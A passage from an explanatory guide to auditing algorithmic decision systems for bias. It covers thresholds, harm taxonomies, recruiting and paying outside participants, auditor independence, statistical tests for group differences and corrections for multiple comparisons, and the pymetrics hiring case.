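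Coston recommends setting thresholds before developing the model, and warns against repeatedly changing the model, its inputs or its target until a test gives the desired result. Developers who expect to need a fairer alternative should include it in the test plan from the start. No single threshold suits every system, and *Applied and Filtered* argues that regulators should make organisations justify their methods and benchmarks instead of prescribing a fixed procedure. Choosing a threshold of two points rather than five is also a judgment about how much harm to tolerate, so the people who would suffer that harm have a good claim to help make it.

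### Systems that score, write or act

The main risk from a system that scores people is a harm of allocation, in which someone loses money, a job or care. The classification in *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) also covers harms of service quality and of representation. A harm of service quality occurs when a system works worse for some people, as the pulse oximeter did. A harm of representation occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group, even if nobody loses a benefit.

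Suppose a city introduces an AI assistant for people who need housing. If it only ranks applications, auditors can compare selection rates between groups. If it also writes replies, there may be no clear decision to count. Auditors need to collect realistic questions, write them in different languages and dialects, and judge whether some applicants get vaguer or less accurate advice. They should also check the replies for assumptions about the person asking. They need to test more than the underlying language model, because whoever sets up the assistant adds standing instructions, known as a system prompt. *Position is Power* (2025) reports that these prompts affect how fairly a model behaves, and recommends that audits include them. If the city later edits the prompt, the audit's results may no longer hold.

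The scope grows again if the assistant can act, for instance by closing files or sending warnings. Auditors have to list every action it can take and note whether a person confirms it and whether anyone can undo it. They also need to follow cases from beginning to end, because small differences can add up. An assistant that asks migrants for one extra document at each stage may cause more of them to miss a deadline, even if it never refuses anyone.

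### Anticipating harms with stakeholders

ECHO, first released in December 2025, is a method for anticipating an AI system's harms early in its development. Its creators tried it on two uses of AI, diagnosing disease and hiring. For each use, they prepared short scenarios about five kinds of bias from four points of view: a patient or job applicant, a marginalised group of patients or applicants, the developer, and the hospital or company. They drafted the resulting 40 scenarios with help from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In one, a company has trained its screening system on past employees, most of them men from elite universities.

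The participants were 251 students at two European universities, most of them studying technical subjects. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each from a list. GPT-4 also answered, and the researchers added its answers to the totals. They then built a grid called an ethical matrix for each field, with the people affected in the rows, the kinds of bias in the columns, and the most often chosen harms in the cells.

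Participants expected different harms from diagnostic and hiring systems. For patients, damage to health and wellbeing was the most common answer, or tied for it, under all five kinds of bias, chosen by 47% to 80% of participants. For job applicants, the usual answer was a lost opportunity. Participants mostly expected diagnostic systems to stereotype groups of patients, but more often expected hiring systems to demean groups of applicants. If a diagnostic system relied on poor measurements, 63% thought it would also deny patients the chance to define their own identity. Participants also expected harm to developers and organisations. For example, 56% expected developers of a hiring system to lose control when a company used it in a way they hadn't designed it for.

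An audit team could use such a grid to choose its tests. The team might check a diagnostic system for missed illness and examine how the system describes groups of patients. For a hiring system, it might check selection rates and look for demeaning language.

The findings are weak evidence about real harms. Each scenario received only about 16 answers, and the pattern of harms differed clearly between kinds of bias only for groups of patients. The students were not answering as experienced hospital managers or recruiters, and some chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. Each scenario also described the bias, so participants predicted the consequences of a known fault, and they could only pick harms from a list. A team that repeated the exercise with claimants and caseworkers could add a blank space for harms missing from the list. It might also put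 harms to society as a whole back on the list, which the researchers left out because such harms are hard to trace to particular design decisions. Without that option, participants had no obvious way to object to the system itself.

### Whether an auditor may question the purpose

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has fixed its objective may "certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation", a risk they call "bias laundering". Officials make a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and the system passes its tests and returns to the public with an auditor's approval. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They also want affected communities to be able to influence the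 objective before deployment.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes a possible example in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a tool to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The county says it sought community input, and it held six meetings about the project. According to the study, however, the county's documents treat organisations that provide services as "the community", and the process filtered out objections to the tool's premise before participation began. The documents don't discuss whether it is ethical to treat signs of poverty as signs that a child is at risk. The county's 2024 evaluation measured accuracy and racial disparities, neither of which can answer that question. The documents may omit objections that people made at the meetings.

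One objection to auditors challenging the policy itself is that they have no mandate to set it. Voters can remove the elected politicians who decide how strictly to police benefit claims, but nobody elects the auditor. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, uses Birhane and colleagues' definition of an audit as an assessment against stated expectations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly describes audits as formal assurance, which includes reporting on compliance with regulations and standards. An auditor who rejects the policy itself is arguably no longer auditing. Institutions may also refuse access to an auditor they expect to campaign against the project.

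Auditors can avoid much of this dispute by holding an institution to its own stated purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a hospital programme meant for people with complex health needs used a tool that selected patients by something else, so they didn't need to tell hospitals whom to help. An auditor can likewise tell a welfare office that its fraud model mostly predicts honest mistakes, without taking a view on how the office should treat fraud. Legality is also within the auditor's mandate, because a legislature has already set the standard.

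Cases are harder when a system does exactly what the institution wants and people object to the aim. Neither better data nor an auditor can settle whether poverty should count as a risk to a child, but an auditor can record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and who disagreed. Affected people don't need an auditor's mandate to oppose a policy that governs them, and Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, did oppose Smart Check. The audit's scope should therefore specify in advance who will receive such objections and who has to answer them. If nobody has to answer them, the auditors should state in their report that they did not examine whether the institution ought to have the system, so that officials can't present a pass as approval of the policy.

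## Choosing outside participants and setting their terms

Once the benefits office in the earlier example has a written scope, no single group of outsiders can carry out the whole audit. An independent auditor may not know what caseworkers do with a flag on a busy day. Caseworkers may be reluctant to say that their own past judgments skewed the training data. Few claimants could tell whether a gap between two error rates is larger than chance would produce.

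It therefore makes sense to choose participants for each task. The auditor should lead on measurement, caseworkers on labels and working routines, and claimants on what counts as harm. All three should help set the pass mark.

An audit of RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, illustrates how much an auditor's findings depend on whom the auditor asks. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, report that prison staff, who supply the tool with information, didn't know how it worked and didn't feel able to contradict its estimates. The prisoners were among the people least aware that it existed. Interviews with prisoners alone would have revealed little about how staff treat the scores. The auditors used a separate statistical analysis to examine how well the scores predict reoffending, which neither group could have told them.

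Organisers tend to involve the people who will use a system rather than those it will judge. Recruiters use CV-screening software, for example, but applicants suffer from its errors. For *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who organise participation in machine learning projects. Most prioritised intended users, such as doctors, and found affected people harder to involve. One said of a diagnostic tool that "we're nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development".

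Invented users cannot replace outside participants either. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) spoke to 12 staff members at nine technology companies for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. One team had tried to audit a recommendation system with fictional user profiles. The team gave up on the idea that white employees could see the product as Black artists would, because the employees had made up the profiles themselves.

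### Degrees of independence

An auditor can be independent of the developer and still depend on someone who wants the system approved. An auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses the auditor, pays for the audit, sets its scope, controls access and can block the report. If the developer does all five, the auditor is close to an employee. If the benefits office hires the auditor, the developer loses much of its influence, but the office may have promised savings that depend on the system passing. A regulator or a charitable foundation could pay instead, though an auditor without the developer's cooperation may see very little of the system. *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing* (O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, 2025) therefore sets out different steps for systems that are transparent, translucent or opaque to the auditor.

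An auditor who hopes the client will hire them again has a reason to be lenient, and can be lenient without falsifying anything by choosing a favourable measure. In the earlier table of right and wrong flags, the choice of measure alone decided which group appeared to fare worse. Warning signs include a report that omits who paid for it, a scope that leaves out the most disputed group, and a firm that publishes only its favourable audits. It helps to pay a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result and to let outside participants approve the scope, although neither removes the auditor's hope of another contract.

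Unpaid experts have interests too. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, a non-profit's 2025 guide for companies, points out that academics may want a technology company's funding or a chance to see how it works internally. It also warns that a company's own employees may hold back criticism for fear of losing their jobs. The benefits office's caseworkers could have the same fear, so someone other than their manager should interview them.

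### Recruitment and who it misses

Community organisations can reach people who would ignore a letter from a company or a government office. Galdon-Clavell and her co-authors work for the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms with such groups. To audit Azul, a tool that estimates life insurance prices from a scan of the customer's face, they recruited people with Down syndrome through Cedown Jerez, an association that had supported the participants for years. For a study of ride-hailing apps, they needed to know where Roma communities live in Spain. Official records were lacking, but the Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a Roma support organisation, had its own data.

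Recruiting through organisations leaves out people who belong to none or who disagree with the one that speaks for them. Organisations also influence who gets invited. According to Partnership on AI, companies struggle to judge a group's legitimacy, and small local groups are harder to find than national ones. Some groups will decline because the work would distract from their main purpose or damage their reputation.

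An open call can reach people outside those networks. The PHAWM project, a British research programme that develops ways for people without AI expertise to audit AI, advertised through posters, social media and the mailing lists of local groups. It chose 12 people from 96 candidates, giving priority to marginalised groups (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*). This probably produced a more varied group than taking the first 12 to reply. But one of Cooper and Zafiroglu's interviewees asked of such recruitment, "who cares enough to be part of it in the first place?" An open call still misses people who never see it, have no spare evenings or don't expect anyone to listen.

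Paid online panels are faster and can supply hundreds of people. But they leave out people who lack a suitable device, a good connection or confidence in the panel's language, and these may be the people most likely to struggle with an online benefits form. Panel members may also never have claimed a benefit, and an organiser can't easily check what they say about themselves without intruding on their privacy. A market research firm can do the recruiting, but the organiser may not be able to tell how good the firm's links with a community are.

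Many organisers use the contacts they already have. Six of the 12 company employees in Deng and colleagues' study relied heavily on personal networks or previous users. One American company with few Asian employees couldn't find people in Japan and Korea to judge how its system labelled a sea whose name the two countries dispute. Another team considered combinations of identities until the list "blew up into a billion different categories". Organisers can keep the list shorter by starting from the harms in the audit's scope. For example, if the office fears that disabled parents will misread the form, it should look for disabled parents.

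An audit also needs several outside participants. If one in five disabled parents has had a particular problem, a single randomly chosen parent has a 20% chance of knowing about it. With five, the chance that at least one knows is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and with ten it is about 89%. Members of the same organisation often have similar experiences, so the real figures may be lower. Combining two or three recruitment routes is probably better than adding more people from one.

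### Terms to settle in writing

Companies that invite public participation usually keep most of the control. Partnership on AI notes that these companies can end the exercise at any time and use the information they collect as they see fit. Participants who want different terms need to get them in writing. The table gives example terms for the benefits office, most of which answer questions in the guide for companies to ask themselves.

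| Term | What to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The rate, and which hours count | £20 an hour for meetings and reading, whatever people find |
| Costs | Travel, childcare, interpreters, equipment | The office books and pays for these directly |
| Time | Number, length and timing of sessions | Three two-hour evening sessions and two hours of reading |
| Access | Which parts of the model, data and documents people see | A test version, the list of inputs, results by group and the reasons for design choices, but no claimants' files |
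| Training | What people learn before they start | Half a day with worked examples of wrong flags and missed cases |
| Confidentiality | What stays secret, and until when | Personal data permanently, technical details until the decision on release |
| Participants' own data | Storage, use and withdrawal | The auditor keeps the names, and people can withdraw statements until the report is final |
| Publication | Who may publish, and who may comment first | The office has 30 days to correct facts but can't block the report |
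| Answers | Who replies to findings, and by when | The head of benefits replies to each finding in writing within four weeks |
| Power | Whether people advise, co-decide or can stop the project | Participants and the office agree the pass mark together |

Participants' pay need not be a large part of the budget. PHAWM paid £40 per person for each two-hour workshop, and its three workshops drew 12, 10 and 9 people, for a total of £1,240 before staff and room costs. Paying for exploration is harder because nobody can say beforehand what a good result looks like. One of Deng and colleagues' interviewees wondered whether to pay people "for just chatting", and another team dropped a plan to reward good feedback because it couldn't define "good". Paying for time avoids the need to define good feedback and doesn't tempt anyone to report trivial faults. Organisers should also check that the payment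 won't reduce a participant's benefits.

Participants can do little with access to a system unless someone explains it to them. PHAWM's participants wanted a lot of information about data, performance and policies, and the researchers worried about overwhelming them. The reasons behind a design may be more useful than further statistics. A company team told Deng and colleagues that users gave more critical feedback once they knew why the team had made its choices. Demonstrations help people understand what a system does, but Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that showing a model at the start may rule out the option of not using one. The office could hold its first discussion, about late payments and confusing forms, before demonstrating the model.

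The parties' interests conflict most over confidentiality. Companies fear that rivals will learn about their models. One interviewee told Deng and colleagues that users had looked for the worst possible output and turned it into a story for social media instead of reporting it. But a broad secrecy agreement could prevent a claimant from warning neighbours about a fault that affects them, and university researchers and campaign groups may refuse to work without permission to publish. A fixed delay before publication gives developers time to repair a fault without letting them hide the finding.

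Participants may also have reason to fear the institution. A claimant who criticises the benefits office depends on it for next month's rent, so the agreement should forbid retaliation and keep participants' names from the office. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend written consent that states what data auditors collect, how long they keep it and where they share it. They also suggest giving ages instead of birth dates and leaving out workplaces, because a few ordinary details can identify someone in a small community.

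### How much power to give

If outside participants only advise, the decision stays with an institution that voters or courts can hold responsible. Advisers can speak freely, and the arrangement is quick to set up. But officials can ignore their advice without consequence. Requiring officials to answer each finding in writing, with reasons, makes the advice slightly harder to ignore.

Sharing a decision with participants works best for questions that technical skill can't settle, such as how large a gap between groups to tolerate. It takes longer, and participants need enough training to know what they are agreeing to. They also share the blame for the result. An official could tell a claimant that claimants' representatives approved the threshold, even if those representatives had argued for a stricter one and lost. The minutes should therefore record dissent.

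The power to stop a project gives participants the most influence, and a few institutions come close to granting it. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America in which local experts took control of testing and could decide whether a model was ready for use. The objection is that a dozen unelected people could block something that would benefit thousands. One of the interviewees said, "Innovation is not a consensus-building process". An institution that faces a veto also has a reason to choose agreeable participants. One compromise is to let participants suspend a release. If they show that the system fails a criterion everyone agreed on beforehand, release waits until a named official, who can still overrule them, has answered publicly.

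Deng and colleagues asked company staff to compare an audit run by developers with one in which users choose the system, set the rules and write the reports. Several expected user-led audits to produce more fundamental criticism, including that a product shouldn't exist. They also feared that louder users would drown out marginalised ones in these audits, and suggested that someone should moderate the discussion.

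### Five formats

Each format gives participants different work, and an audit can use several of them at different stages.

| Format | Steps | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | Appoint members; brief them; meet before each major decision; send written advice; receive a written reply | Advice on purpose, scope and pass mark |
| Facilitated workshop | Explain the system; list whom it affects and how; combine and rank the harms; propose ways to measure them | A ranked list of harms |
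| Structured rating | Collect examples of output; agree definitions and a scale; have several people rate each example; compare ratings by group | Numbers on known kinds of harm |
| Open-ended probing | Explain the task; let people write their own test cases; have them inspect the output and report each failure; repeat the test to confirm it | Failures that nobody had listed |
| Community-led audit | Choose the system with the community; study its context; check what access is possible; agree a method; collect and analyse data; recommend action | Evidence the community can use |

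An advisory panel suits the early stages, when there may be no system to test. Its members can return to the same issues for months and notice if the developers drop a promise from the plans. But a panel that just reads documents will know only what the developers put in them, so it needs results from one of the other formats before it advises on release.

PHAWM's workshops are a detailed example of the second format. They examined SPARRA, which the Scottish health service uses to predict who will need emergency hospital care in the next year. In the first workshop, participants said who should audit the system and when, and filled in a grid showing whom it might affect and whether the effect would be good or bad. The facilitators reduced the bad effects to seven harms. In the second workshop, participants rated each harm for likelihood and impact, then tried to devise measures. The third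 workshop covered the design of auditing software.

The harm participants clearly ranked highest was that patients with few resources might get inaccurate scores and therefore late diagnoses. Measuring this harm was much harder than identifying it. Participants proposed comparing the average scores of patients with low and adequate resources, using income or employment to tell them apart, but SPARRA's data contained neither. Equal averages wouldn't have shown that the scores were accurate, since one group may be sicker. An auditor could have helped with the formula, but only after someone had named the harm. The missing data was also a useful finding, because developers may have to collect more data before anyone can check for this bias.

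The project's later work supports this. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and ten co-authors, 2026) reports that participants named effects missing from existing lists of AI harms but needed help with measurement. According to University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), the 17 participants included patient representatives, teachers and parents. They examined SPARRA and a prototype that analyses children's speech to help psychologists understand a child's bond with a caregiver. Participants wanted to record benefits as well as harms, and asked for a third verdict for effects that neither passed nor failed. Step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures helped them. PHAWM has since built a free, open-source tool for such audits, which Futurescot,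 a Scottish technology news site, says is meant for people without much background in AI.

These workshops show what people can contribute when researchers support them well. Nobody ran an ordinary expert audit alongside them, so they can't be used to judge how much one would have missed.

Practitioners may work better in their own setting. For *Whose Knowledge Counts* (2026), researchers went to two public elementary schools in Hawai'i, one with a Hawaiian-language programme. After a short talk about auditing, some teachers drew storyboards of a task they used AI for, a cultural misrepresentation they feared, and a tool that would help them decide whether to use the AI. A benefits office could ask caseworkers to draw the path of a flagged claim, which might expose steps the official procedure omits.

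Structured ratings give auditors numbers they can compare, but combining those numbers can hide the bias auditors are looking for. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's reply, and five of them belong to the group it describes. Four of those five find it demeaning, as do three of the other 95. A majority vote would pass the reply because only 7% of all raters object, even though 80% of those in the group it describes do. One of Deng and colleagues' interviewees said that ordinary rating projects discard a person who keeps disagreeing with everyone else, while in a bias audit that person may have noticed something the others missed. Auditors should report ratings by group and ask dissenters for their reasons.

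Open-ended probing lets participants test a system without a fixed list of examples. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) argue in *End-User Audits* that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of. They built a system to help non-technical users form hypotheses, find evidence and communicate results. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a similar sequence for generative AI. In one version, 71 students wrote their own scenarios, inspected the system's responses, and reported each failure with its type and severity. In the other, AI agents helped with all three steps.

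Any guidance given to participants can influence what they look for. Company staff told Deng and colleagues that users without guidance misunderstood the task or left out details, but that users asked, for instance, whether an output is biased against women might look only for that bias. Organisers could start with a session without hints and introduce a list of known harms afterwards. The 71 students were meant to resemble ordinary users, so a test with people like them can't replace one with claimants.

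### Eticas's community-led audits

Eticas gives communities a part in every stage of an audit. Its method has nine steps:

1. Choose a system to audit.
2. Study its context and what people have experienced.
3. Map everyone involved, including who has power over whom.
4. Check which data the auditor can lawfully obtain.
5. Build alliances with communities and organisations.
6. Design the method.
7. Collect data.
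8. Analyse it.
9. Recommend remedies.

The community's role depends on the technique. Members help design and run the tests in an experiment with real users, but mostly advise and observe in a code review. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also want the auditor and the community to plan from the start how they will use the results, such as by going to court or campaigning for a new policy.

Most of Eticas's audits concern systems already in use. Women in AI's *Empowering Communities to Audit AI* (2025) describes Eticas's recent guide as a process for assessing systems without insider access. An audit before release has to change some steps, because people can't donate records of their normal use of a system that nobody uses yet. They can try a test version if the developer provides one. In the European Union, they can also request the personal data an institution already holds about them, which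 would help auditors examine how caseworkers treat people now.

Working with an institution may limit the community's freedom, since whoever provides the test version can withdraw it. Eticas's examples are good evidence that organisations can supply trust, contacts and data that auditors lack, but they come from the foundation that promotes the method and don't compare its results with those of other audits.

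### Obstacles inside companies

Even well-chosen participants may find that a company doesn't act on what they say. In 2023, all 12 of Deng and colleagues' interviewees said that managers and colleagues wanted clear numbers. When one interviewee brought "a complex story" instead of a percentage, a product manager called it distracting. Half doubted that their companies would fully support such audits, mainly because of the risk of bad publicity. Eight said companies respond to some users before others. One of them called this "yelling power" and said a complaint from a famous research institute would take priority over one from a community college student.

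Another interviewee said that data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve tests with a marginalised community, but the company had none because it had never counted that community among its users. All 12 interviewees also had trouble obtaining demographic information for legal and privacy reasons, which made it harder to find the right people and to know whose views they had heard.

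The interviewees had all tried involving users, so companies with no interest in the idea may do worse. Later sources suggest that some of these problems persist. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) finds that most participatory efforts in AI remain limited in scope. PHAWM's 2026 results suggest that better support can make it easier to turn people's concerns into measures, but a researcher's workshop can't change which complaints a company takes seriously.

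### Token participation and its critics

Participation can fail even when the meetings go well, if the decision was made before they began. The most common signs of this are a contract signed before the first meeting, or an agenda about how to introduce the system rather than whether to introduce it. The problem is older than AI. *Community harm risk assessment review board and a reflective praxis guide* describes research projects that are called participatory even though institutions had already defined the problem and how to address it.

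An outsider can look for signs of the following problems without any technical knowledge. The budget reveals unpaid labour if it includes fees for experts but none for claimants. Unpaid labour also affects who drops out, since people with children or irregular shifts will usually leave first. A report treats one person as the voice of a group if it says "the disabled community felt" when the attendance list has only one disabled person on it. Findings that nobody is required to answer end up in an appendix with no name or date beside them.

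Sloane and colleagues named the broader problem "participation-washing" in 2022. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, they argue that the field must examine every form of inclusion, even the passive kind in which people become data points and get little or nothing in return. Also in 2022, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues warned against treating inclusion as participation and against companies taking over participatory work for their own ends. Partnership on AI's guide provides some evidence for this worry, listing "good PR for a company, an easy win" among the reasons for engaging the public.

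Defenders reply that organisers should improve participation. Cooper and Zafiroglu want organisers to teach people about the technology, argue for their interests and treat frustration and refusal as useful feedback. O'Hara and colleagues designed PHAWM's method to give users more control, partly to avoid participation-washing. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a study of community members who audited public-sector AI, adds that they reveal conflicts of values as well as errors.

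These replies are persuasive about what participation could be, but organisers' goodwill alone can't give participants the power they lack. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's interviews, organisers usually started the projects and decided who took part, what they worked on and how to use their contributions. Written terms answer the critics better than goodwill does, because a participant can point to a broken deadline or an unpaid invoice. If an institution refuses to accept any obligation in writing, a community group has good reason to decline the invitation and say publicly why.

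## Measuring differences between groups

Once the scope and the participants' terms are in writing, the auditors can start comparing how the system treats different groups. A sensible order of work is:

1. Assemble test cases that resemble those at the place of use.
2. Find out, lawfully, which groups people belong to.
3. Choose measures that reflect the harm at stake.
4. Decide whether to compare groups within each job or office, or across all of them.
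5. Test whether chance could explain each gap.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons.
7. Report the uncertainty and the missing data alongside every result.

### Test cases and group membership

The benefits office's own recent applications make better test cases than another city's, and the sample should include applications that nobody investigated. If a group is small, the auditors can add more of its cases. This doesn't distort a comparison of rates between groups, but the auditors must adjust for the extra cases before estimating how many people the system would wrongly flag overall.

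Auditors can determine which group each person belongs to by using existing records, asking the person, or estimating. Laws on collecting this information differ between countries, so auditors should establish the legal basis before they collect any. They also need to keep protected characteristics out of the model's scoring and use them only for the audit, as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) specifies. For example, the auditor could hold the list that links case numbers to ethnicity and give the developers only the totals for each group.

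People may answer more readily if the question doesn't come from the organisation that decides about them. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports a comparison by pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants, of its own survey with the records of four employers. pymetrics found that people were more willing to give their demographic details to it than to the employers. Claimants might similarly tell an auditor things they would rather not tell the benefits office.

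The choice of measure depends on what a wrong result does to people.

| Harm at stake | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
| People lose a job or grant they should have had | Selection rate, and the false negative rate if the auditors know who was suitable |
| People with nothing wrong in their files face an investigation | False positive rate |
| Staff treat a flag as proof | False discovery rate |
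| A community has to put up with many needless investigations | False positive share |
| A chatbot gives some people worse advice | Share of answers that contain an error |

### The impact ratio and the z-test

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer's software recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978.

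The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has since sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC says the withdrawal wouldn't affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, National Law Review reports. Auditors can still use the ratio to describe a gap even if the rule is withdrawn.

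A low ratio may be a coincidence, especially when few people applied. A two-sample z-test divides the gap between two selection rates by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and s is the selection rate for the two groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time.

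Suppose an employer uses the same software for two jobs, and 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each. The last row repeats job 1 with only 20 applicants per group.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60, against B | 2.9 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 0.76, against A | 2.3 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 96 of 200 | 0.96, against B | 0.4 |
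| Job 1, small audit | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.60, against B | 1.3 |

For job 1, the selection rate for both groups together is 80 out of 200, or 0.4. The denominator is √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.02), or about 0.069, and the gap of 0.20 divided by this is 2.9. If the software treated the groups alike, a gap this large would occur about four times in 1,000. Job 2 also fails both tests, but its gap favors the other group.

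Combining the results for the two jobs hides both problems. The combined ratio of 0.96 would pass any audit, although the software disadvantages group B in one job and group A in the other. An applicant from group B who is rejected for job 1 gains nothing when the software favours other members of the group for job 2. The auditor should therefore analyse each job separately. For a benefits system, the auditor might analyse each type of benefit or each local office.

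The small audit has the same ratio as job 1, but chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The software could still be unfair, because the 95% confidence interval, a range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 10 percentage points in favour of B to 50 points in favour of A. An audit with 20 people per group has only about a one in four chance of detecting a true difference between 50% and 30%. An 80% chance would require about 93 people per group. An honest auditor would report that the audit was too small to tell, and give the interval.

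In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If the software selected 50% of 100,000 people in one group and 49% of 100,000 in another, z would be about 4.5, but the ratio would be 0.98. Auditors therefore need z to judge whether a gap is likely to be real and the ratio to judge whether it is large.

The four-fifths rule treats selection as a good outcome, so it can mislead when selection means an investigation. In the benefits office's test, the system flagged 30% of group A and 20% of group B, so members of A were one and a half times as likely to be flagged. But if the auditor counts not being flagged as the good outcome, the rates are 70% and 80%, and their ratio is 0.875, which passes because it is above 0.8. The auditor should report the percentages themselves, so that readers can see the difference between the groups even when the ratio passes.

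### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who makes 100 comparisons at the 5% threshold should expect about five significant gaps by chance, even if the system has no real differences between groups. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. If the employer in the example had ten jobs, a gap would count as significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.5% of the time. The gap for job 1, at about 0.4%, would still count, but the gap for job 2, at about 2.2%, would not.

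The Bonferroni correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can also hide real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. The auditor ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest, then compares the first of ten with 0.5%, the second with 1%, the third with 1.5% and so on. The last probability that is no higher than its threshold counts as a finding, and so do all the probabilities ranked before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the findings to 5%. The method suits an audit that is choosing which jobs to examine more closely, because that examination can clear a job flagged by mistake.

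### What pooling hid at pymetrics

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found the same pattern in real decisions. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened, submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to tell the play of at least 50 current employees from that of other people in its database, then recommends applicants who resemble the employees. Employers are likely to reject anyone it doesn't recommend.

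Across all positions combined, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from White people, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. The researchers also examined each position separately and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so the percentages below refer to fewer than 1,746 positions.

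| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions analysed | Adverse impact before correction | After Benjamini–Hochberg correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) |

The correction removed 40 of the 46 findings for Hispanic applicants but left most of those for Black and Asian applicants. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much legally, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

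Almost 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions, which received 26% of all applications from Black people. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. In Stanford HAI's general-audience article *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers give the example of a tool that looks fair on average but often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs.

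Groups defined by both race and gender fared even worse. About 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against them, measured against the most selected combination of race and gender. Comparing women with men overall showed very little adverse impact, with only 17 positions having it against women and one against men.

### Why earlier checks passed

pymetrics had tried to prevent this. Before releasing a model, it tested the model on people from its database and searched for a version with an impact ratio of at least 0.8. If it couldn't find one, it didn't release a model. Its own researchers later published an analysis of selection rates that found nothing to prompt scrutiny under US law. According to Bommasani and colleagues, that analysis reported only aggregate results.

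In 2020 pymetrics also funded an outside audit of its screening product through a grant to Northeastern University. Wilson and colleagues received the code for seven completed models, one of them with its data. To protect their independence, they took payment before pymetrics saw the findings, didn't tell it which tests they would run, and kept the right to publish after giving it 30 days to fix any problems. They fed the code manipulated training data but couldn't produce a biased model that it failed to detect. They concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to the limits they had stated.

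The audit had substantial limits. The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups, partly because the company might face legal action if it chose a less accurate model to protect groups that regulators don't recognise. The auditors also didn't examine whether the games predict performance at work.

Most importantly, the audit covered tests on a general group from the company's database, typically more than 10,000 people with equal numbers from each protected group. The people who apply for a particular job may be quite different from this group. Wilson and colleagues recognised this and said they couldn't directly check how representative the group was. They were somewhat reassured that pymetrics retests its models on real applicants, but the audit didn't cover this retesting.

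This mismatch could explain how a model passed before release and then showed adverse impact in use, though nobody has tested this. Some models may also have passed narrowly, and a model with a ratio of 0.82 in the laboratory can easily fall below 0.8 among a few hundred applicants. In either case, an auditor could learn more before release by testing the model on recent applicants for the same job.

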